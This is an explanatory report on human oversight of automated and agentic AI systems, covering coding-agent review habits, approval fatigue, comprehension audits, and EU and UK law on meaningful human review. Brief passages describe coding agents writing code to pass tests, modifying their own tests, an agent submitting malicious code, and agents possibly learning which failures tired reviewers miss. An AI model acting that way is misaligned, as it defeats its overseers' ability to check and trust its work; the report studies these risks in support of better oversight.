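People can also engage closely with a proposal and still adopt the agent's view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had told the agent to argue for one option, picked at random, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. When analysts had already stated a preference, they switched 60% of the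 time if the agent argued for the alternative and 6% of the time if it agreed with them. Yet 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The experiment suggests that little can be inferred from the 39% rejection rate about the plans people accept. A user may reject a plan because it lacks a feature, then accept the agent's choices wherever they have no firm opinion.

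### Plans and passing tests as proof

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they review an agent's work once it has finished. Few had watched the agent while it worked, and many used shortcuts to judge what it produced.

One shortcut was to assume that the code followed the plan, if the developer had worked through the plan and it was good. This saves a great deal of reading and may be another reason why plans get more scrutiny than commands, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan. One developer described agents making an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting decision hours later. A dangerous command like those in Anthropic's study would be unlikely to appear in the plan.

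Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. A test is a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. One developer argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That is correct in principle, but somebody would then have to review the tests as carefully as they would have reviewed the code. For example, if a shop wants a 10% discount on every order and the only test checks that a £100 order costs £90, code that charges £90 for every order would pass.

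Coding agents make this problem worse because they can write code aimed at passing the test. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that if an agent can run the checking program during development, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user requested. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that agents may even modify their own tests.

Other developers in the interviews skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit". Such a review takes effort but catches only the errors a beginner can recognise, much like the checks of emissions figures in section 3.

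Some of this rationing of attention was sensible. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Another approved every line individually because colleagues' decisions depended on someone knowing exactly what the code did. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary ways of coping with more information than a person can handle, which is close to Lipsky's view of welfare workers. Their evidence is limited, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. The interviews also date from mid-2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Agents now work for much longer without help, so there is more to review at the end.

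### Code that nobody reads

The amount of code has grown most visibly at the companies that build the agents. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, engineers there now make about five times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) as six months earlier, and one described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

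*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer outside the case study whose weekly output had risen from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Someone reading full-time would have to get through 250 to 500 lines an hour to keep up. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes him alongside an Anthropic employee who described days when everything broke and the employee had no idea why.

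Remarks like these come from a few individuals, but Bodkin and colleagues measured how people review code in public AI projects. They examined pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for review, from 224 organisations. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed held steady at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36% of its early 2024 level.

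This looks like formal compliance, with as many sign-offs as before but less thought behind each. However, the typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as ever, spread over far more lines. Some of the extra code may have needed little comment, or automated tools may have caught problems before a person looked. Review fell most clearly for accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests in the latest figures, down from about half, although the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

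Reading less of the code has not yet led to an obvious decline in its quality at Anthropic. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the company found no difference between human and agent code on several measures of later correction or deletion. However, those measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed, and people are less likely to notice faults in code they don't read. Human review can still stop serious harm. According to Scientific American, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that a person maintaining a public software project had rejected malicious code from an AI agent.

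### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing a goal. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can absorb them, so the user falls back on quick, habitual judgements. Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues also expect the user to lose some of the skill that checking requires (section 4).

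Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless approvals could shape how AI agents behave, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour more such summaries, which get even less scrutiny. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed coding agent.

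One objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a result to evaluate, while an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They partly agree that better explanations and activity logs might solve the problem, but note that a tired person still has to read them and that an explanation can itself be wrong. Another objection is that AI systems will become so reliable at doing what people intend that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval can't produce such reliability if the people giving approval have stopped paying attention.

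The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits their argument about fatigue, but it happened within single sessions, so a night's sleep might reverse it. Their case for a lasting decline rests mostly on research into other kinds of work and on developers' own accounts, including those in an interview study of 17 developers that Passi co-wrote. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often suggests that at least some people adapt. None of this research has followed the same developers for a year or more to see whether they get worse at finding an agent's mistakes.

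### Asking people to explain what they approved

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means the AI does most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They propose a *comprehension audit*, which tests what the responsible people know about the AI-written research code and experiments they have approved.

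An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, study it and then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer the questions. Each important part would need at least one person who understood it thoroughly. Nobody would have to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, since researchers in the field often can't.

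If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, a department could lose its authority to release anything. The proposal would penalise the organisation and rules out disciplining individuals, partly to avoid creating the moral crumple zones that Elish described.

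Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need to examine 90 for the same chance. They could improve their odds by choosing projects with signs of hurried review, but the results would not show how common failures were across the company.

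No AI company has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. Teams might cram between the notice and the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access might hesitate to halt a release. Competing companies would also have a reason to weaken the standard. Even an honest pass would show only that somebody understood the work, because a team can explain its design well and still have approved code with a mistake in it.

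## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

No law yet makes organisations prove that their reviewers understand what they approve, as a comprehension audit would. Existing rules mostly depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Green found three approaches in the 41 policy documents he surveyed.

Twenty of the 41 policies Green reviewed are passed or proposed laws that restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 require that people keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. Ten of those 14 concern American risk-assessment tools that Green included because they were controversial, so the count doesn't show how common this approach is worldwide. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input because some involvement is superficial. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must have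 the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what these policies assume they can. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The experiments in section 3 mostly support him, but child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did notice many faulty scores (section 5). His evidence therefore shows that lawmakers can't take good oversight for granted, but it doesn't show that good oversight is impossible.

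Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system were mainly responsible.

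The same problem appears in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, while one that does change sentences brings back the court's original worry. (His alternative, which puts the burden of proof on the agency, comes up in the next section.)

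### How a token signature can satisfy the law

Most of the "solely" rules follow Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. People can then usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

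If the benefits agency wanted its AI system to decide claims alone, it would probably need a law that allows this and protects claimants, and it would have to give them meaningful information about the system's logic. Alternatively, it could have the officer click "approve" on every proposal. At three seconds each, 1,000 claims a month would take 50 minutes, and on a literal reading Article 22 would no longer apply. Green warns that such rules may therefore encourage organisations to add superficial oversight. Claimants would then be worse off than under open automation, because their files would still go unread and they would lose the rights that come with an automated decision.

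European data protection authorities said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. Their guidelines also require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law. In 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office advised that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 merely because a person has "rubberstamped" it.

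Some of this guidance treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that decisions are really automated. That standard would flag Reviewer C in section 1, who approved everything, but C could satisfy the regulator by overriding the system on random claims, as Reviewer B did. Green adds that if a system needs frequent overrides to be trustworthy, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

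### When does human involvement count?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since looked beyond who formally makes the decision. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

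The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

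After this judgment, a bank employee's signature on each refusal may not be enough to take the score outside Article 22. But the Court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, or what the employee would have to do differently. The case also involved a score from one organisation and a decision by another, whereas the benefits agency produces the score and makes the decision itself.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly, so that a decision can count as automated if an earlier automated step was decisive, even when the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The EDPS similarly recommends, as a precaution rather than a legal interpretation, that an organisation presume a system is deciding when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Either approach would be unfair to an office that reviews carefully if a court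 measured reliance by approval rates alone (section 1).

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what human reviewers had done in a case against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. Uber said that staff on its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that, in the court's view, Uber had not shown that this work was much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

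The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, reversing the lower court's finding, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. So the drivers were entitled to an explanation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly rejected information requests from three of the four drivers, while the fourth had not shown enough.

The ruling is useful because it counted Uber's lack of evidence against the company. A claimant can rarely find out how long an officer spent on a file, but the agency can. However, a company could probably pass this test by phoning a few drivers and keeping good notes, even if its reviewers missed most of the software's mistakes.

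The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so people can lose that right when a human genuinely reviews the decision. Metikoš criticises this limit because a driver may need an explanation just as much when an algorithm strongly influenced the person who made the decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020 and did not limit the right to solely automated decisions.

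In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the regulator said that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, describes the regulator's concern as a lack of meaningful human assessment. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. A fine that large gives companies a strong reason to document their reviews, and perhaps to improve them.

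Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided people can learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. British organisations therefore have less to gain from a token reviewer, although these safeguards still do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

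These tests apply to individual decisions, so they are awkward to apply to a routine. With the same training and authority throughout, the benefits officer might be meaningfully involved in the claims that get a careful reading but not in the many that get a glance (section 2). A claimant would need to know which kind of reading the claim got, and the signature doesn't show that.

### What the AI Act requires

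The EU's AI Act also regulates the conditions in which reviewers work. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system (the software vendor in the benefits example), and the deployer, which uses it (the welfare agency).

Under Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reproduce in full, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to:

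- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This would cover the Polish counsellors whose managers discouraged overrides (section 1), because staff who dare not use their right to override hardly have authority. The article does not explicitly mention time. A regulator could argue that nine minutes per claim is inadequate support, but an agency could reply that the law sets no minimum.

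Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would wrongly accept 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16%. In practice the benefit is likely to be smaller, because two strangers who look alike may fool both reviewers. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those fields can do serious harm.

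None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Until the duties apply, a claimant in the EU who suspects that a reviewer approved a decision without properly checking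 it has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

Some systems may also fall outside the oversight duties. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement in advance. Providers cannot exempt a listed system that profiles people, because it always counts as high-risk.

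### Is awareness a remedy?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only automation bias. The legislative history contains no explanation for this choice. Reviewers can also distrust accurate systems (section 3), and a provider that worries only about automation bias might design software that encourages them to object too often. The unnecessary overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines.

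The Act requires providers to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias, but not to reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not remove the bias (section 3), and a warning gives the benefits officer no more time to read. A vendor might still conclude that a warning on the login screen is enough. The Wisconsin court also relied on a warning when it required every COMPAS score to come with a list of known concerns.

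The explicit duty concerning automation bias is also badly matched to the causes, because it falls only on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, accountability and screen design among the causes. The provider controls the screen design, but the deployer sets the workload and chooses the reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer should share the duty, since Article 26 requires competent and well-supported reviewers, and that measures against automation bias must work, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

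Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) make a related complaint in *Better together?*, that the Act lacks provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long a person should do it. Both matter for approval fatigue, which a rule about who reviews the claims does not prevent.

These gaps may be especially serious in the agencies Lipsky studied. *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* (Constantino, 2022) tested a draft of Article 14 against the working conditions of police departments and other street-level bureaucracies. It argued that the draft might fail there, partly because it gave little attention to the overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act requires deployers to support their reviewers but does not address the long queues and conflicting goals that produce routines, so an agency could train every officer and still give each of them 1,000 claims a month.

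Defenders of the Act can reply that a law covering every industry has to be general, and that technical standards will supply the detail. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with new evidence. If research showed that login warnings don't work, a vendor could no longer rely on one. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the causes of automation bias, and that industry may have too much influence over the standards. A standard could also recommend good working conditions without giving an agency the money to provide them.

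A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine once the duties apply, but a regulator would first have to prove the breach, which is difficult when the duty concerns what a reviewer is aware of. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody enforces the requirement to provide a competent overseer, which is too strong given the possible fines. McClune also complains that nobody explains how to provide one, which is largely fair while the standards are unfinished.

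### How could a regulator test compliance?

A single wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, since a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually be too expensive for a court case. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers had been told and look for signs of inattention in the timing of their approvals. Timing would be strong evidence against Cigna's reviewers, who reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per denial (section 6), but much weaker evidence against an officer who took nine minutes.

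Outside court, a regulator could use a checklist, test how reviewers perform, or do both. The checklist questions below are based on examples from Langer and colleagues. The tests show how an inspector might check the same points in the benefits office.

| Requirement | Checklist question | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Has someone told the officer about it? | Does the officer reject wrong proposals that look convincing? |
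| Understanding the system's limits | Has the officer had training? | Can the officer pick out the kinds of claim it often gets wrong? |
| Power to override | Can the officer change the result? | Does the officer correct planted errors and leave right answers alone? |
| Power to stop the system | Is there a stop button? | In a drill, does the officer recognise a breakdown and press it? |

An office can pass every item in the middle column and still do harm. Suppose an inspector mixes 100 claims with wrong AI proposals and 1,000 with right ones into an officer's ordinary queue. The officer corrects 20 of the wrong proposals, a hit rate of 20%, and wrongly changes ten of the right ones, a false override rate of 1%. If the AI is wrong on 3% of real claims, an officer who reviews 1,000 claims a month will correct about six of the 30 errors and add about ten, so claimants would get fewer wrong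 decisions without the review.

The test takes 165 hours, though, at nine minutes for each of the 1,100 claims. That is more time than the officer spends on claims in a month. A smaller test would be quicker but would give only a rough estimate of the hit rate (section 1). Langer and colleagues add that inspectors might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed.

The inspector also needs a standard for judging whether oversight is effective, and the AI Act doesn't set one. The inspector could start from the EDPS's definition of effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Under that definition, the agency would have to show that its final decisions are better than the AI's proposals alone. The comparison should give extra weight to wrongful refusals, because the purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety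 and fundamental rights, not to minimise the total number of errors.

Even experts sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a vendor of hiring software treats its results as unfair if women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. Women's rate is 75% of men's, so the result is unfair under the vendor's rule, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. An employer might reasonably consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. An inspector can't judge whether a reviewer decided such a case correctly without first deciding what fairness requires.

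Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with performance tests where a checklist leaves doubt. This would spare small companies the cost of a full study, but the worst offices could escape testing if their paperwork was perfect. A regulator could prevent this by testing a random sample of offices, including some with perfect checklists. Setting the pass mark beforehand would also help, because without concrete standards an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible.

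## Which changes make human review catch more errors?

When an office fails a regulator's test, most proposed remedies are meant to make reviewers pay closer attention. Few ease the conflict between reviewers' mandates. Even an attentive benefits officer has nine minutes per claim, and must treat it both uniformly with other claims and on its own facts.

The main drawback of these remedies is usually the extra time they take. The table shows the estimated extra hours for some of them in the benefits office, where one officer has 150 hours a month for 1,000 claims. The estimates are based on an assumed 40 minutes for a careful reading and ten for a written reason.

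| Change | Extra hours a month | Does it ease the conflict of mandates? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer judges every claim carefully before seeing the AI's proposal | 517 | yes, if the agency supplies the hours |
| The agency adds 50 seeded test cases | 7.5 | no |
| A second officer reviews 50 claims blind | 33 | a little |
| The officer writes a reason for each of 970 approvals | 162 | no |
| The officer decides 200 claims without the AI | 103 | no |

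### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

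When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing step therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Over all the questions, however, forcing made no significant difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. If both changes carried over to the benefits office, where 3% are wrong, the officer would catch about six more errors a month but change nearly 50 correct proposals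 to wrong ones. The five-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but with so few wrong proposals, even a one-point loss would outweigh the gain.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, a group that had also gained less in the meal experiment. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing may have worsened automation bias. People can also abandon an answer after committing to it, as the physicians in section 3 did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before seeing the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy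 by 4.8 percentage points, and students' accuracy by 9.6. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both cases.

To form a real first judgement, the officer has to work through the claim without the AI, so the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save. With only nine minutes, the officer may just guess, and then has good reason to give up that answer. People also resist the extra effort. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate it more than people making routine decisions, who tend to abandon such systems. An officer can't abandon the agency's software, but can enter "pay" as the first answer on every file and then accept whatever the AI proposes.

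Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's result may be more useful for measuring review than for improving it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A welfare agency could do this on a few dozen claims a month without slowing down the rest.

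### Explanations and confidence scores

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (section 3) found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) notes. That average covers explanations of very different quality. Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easy to check (section 3), so an agency could show the officer a page reference when a document settles the claim, and leave out the written rationale when no document does. Explanations give little protection against a system with a consistent bias. In a randomised study described in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, such a system made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully undo the damage.

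A confidence score should show the officer where to look. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. It also reports that people agreed more with advice that told them what to do than with neutral descriptions. An officer might therefore be less likely to agree automatically if the screen shows "reported and recorded income differ by £400" instead of "refuse", but would again need time to work out what the difference means.

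### Training and warnings

Teaching people about their own biases has had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals with such training made fewer errors on written test cases in a randomised trial, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors in another study. Both studies concerned clinicians' own reasoning, not advice from a machine. General knowledge of AI seems to help even less. In the review of AI-assisted medicine, such knowledge had no effect on decisions in one study and a harmful effect in another.

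Letting reviewers practise on the system's actual mistakes is more promising in principle, because many reviewers miss errors they don't know how to recognise. The sepsis paper proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. A benefits agency could have new officers spend a day reviewing old claims, some with real AI errors, and go through the answers afterwards. However, people who see a system fail early may become too reluctant to use it.

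Vicente and Matute tested warnings, which are easy to add. In their first experiment, 175 students sorted images of tissue as healthy or diseased by its main colour, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment. In the third, however, which used a task that people could do well unaided, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

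When the students later sorted more images without help, those who had seen a warning were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. This matters for an agency that relies on its officers' independent judgement. A benefits officer may find "wrong in 3% of cases" reassuring. "About 30 of this month's proposals are wrong" gives the same information and might work better as a warning, though neither wording gives the officer more time. Vicente and Matute did not compare the two.

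### Seeded cases and second reviews

Nobody is harmed when an airport screener misses one of the fictional threats described in section 1. A welfare agency that tests its officers with planted refusals would have to make sure that no letter goes out when an officer approves one. Anthropic did something similar in its test of coding agents by changing only the command shown on the screen.

Seeding would also be harder in a welfare office because an invented mistake in a benefits claim may look nothing like the AI's real ones, whereas a picture of a gun looks much like a real gun in an X-ray image. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct AI answers or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. An agency can make as many altered answers as it needs, but they may be unrealistic. An accurate system produces few real mistakes to reuse, so the researchers suggest mixing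 the two.

Adding fifty seeded files with errors each month would raise the share of files containing an error from 3% to nearly 8% and cut the time for each file from nine minutes to about eight and a half. The agency could estimate the officer's hit rate only to within about 14 percentage points, so it would need several months to notice a moderate decline. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed seed should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that seeding is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews, and that people learn to satisfy whatever their employer measures.

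Seeds can't test how an officer judges hardship or good faith (section 2), and officers whose managers praise them for catching seeds may conclude that the rest of the job matters less.

Blind second review can include claims with no agreed answer. If careful officers often disagree about irregular income, the agency learns that its guidance leaves the question open. It can then settle the question or accept that officers will judge it differently. Either choice slightly eases the conflict of mandates.

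Second review corrects few errors directly, though. Fifty random claims contain one or two AI errors on average, and the first officer may already have caught them, so 33 hours of work might correct only one decision. Most of the benefit would have to come from officers reading more carefully because a colleague might decide the same claim. Accountability reduced errors in the flight-simulator experiment (section 3), but that experiment didn't test people working through a queue for months.

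### Reasons, blame and rest

In the example in section 2, the officer had to be 83% sure that the AI was wrong before an override was worth the trouble, partly because only overrides needed a written reason. If approvals need an equally long reason, the writing time cancels out and the threshold falls to w/(a + w), where w is the trouble that a wrong override causes and a is the trouble that a wrong approval causes. With the earlier figures of 40 minutes for w and 20 for a, the threshold is 67%. But writing a ten-minute reason for every approval would take longer than the officer's whole working month. Requiring a one-minute reason for approvals and still a ten-minute one for overrides lowers the threshold only to 82%. Requiring a one-minute reason for both lowers it to 67% and takes about 17 hours a month.

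It is less certain that the reasons would make officers think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both kinds, or none. Those with the assumptions questions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those with the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were lower with the assumptions questions than with none. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most errors, so an agency should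 not judge an approval form by whether its officers like it.

Protecting people who override the AI lowers w. If a mistaken override causes 20 minutes of trouble instead of 40, the threshold in the example falls from 67% to 50%. An agency could inspect approvals and overrides at the same rate, and judge both by what the file showed when the officer decided. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should give an approval they gain from, and that employers should remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. Protection lets officers use their discretion, but it can also shelter careless overrides and favouritism, so the agency still needs to inspect a sample.

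Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks. Rest might have helped Anthropic's testers (section 7), but their hit rate was poor even early in a session, so tiredness was not the main problem.

Unaided practice protects the skill that checking requires, but few offices with a long queue would have time for much of it. If the officer decided 20% of claims alone, the share that Park and colleagues simulated (section 4), the extra work would take more than two-thirds of the month. An agency could save some of that time by using blind second reviews as practice, since the second officer decides those claims without seeing the AI's proposal. But those reviews cover only fifty claims, or 5% of the queue, and nobody knows whether that is enough practice.

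### Fewer approvals and fewer claims

Users of coding agents reject far more plans than single commands (section 7), which is one reason to ask for fewer, more consequential approvals. Mitchell and colleagues propose a list of actions that an agent may take without asking, so that each remaining request deserves attention. An agent could also finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together, which makes it easier to see how they fit. Irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, would still need approval beforehand.

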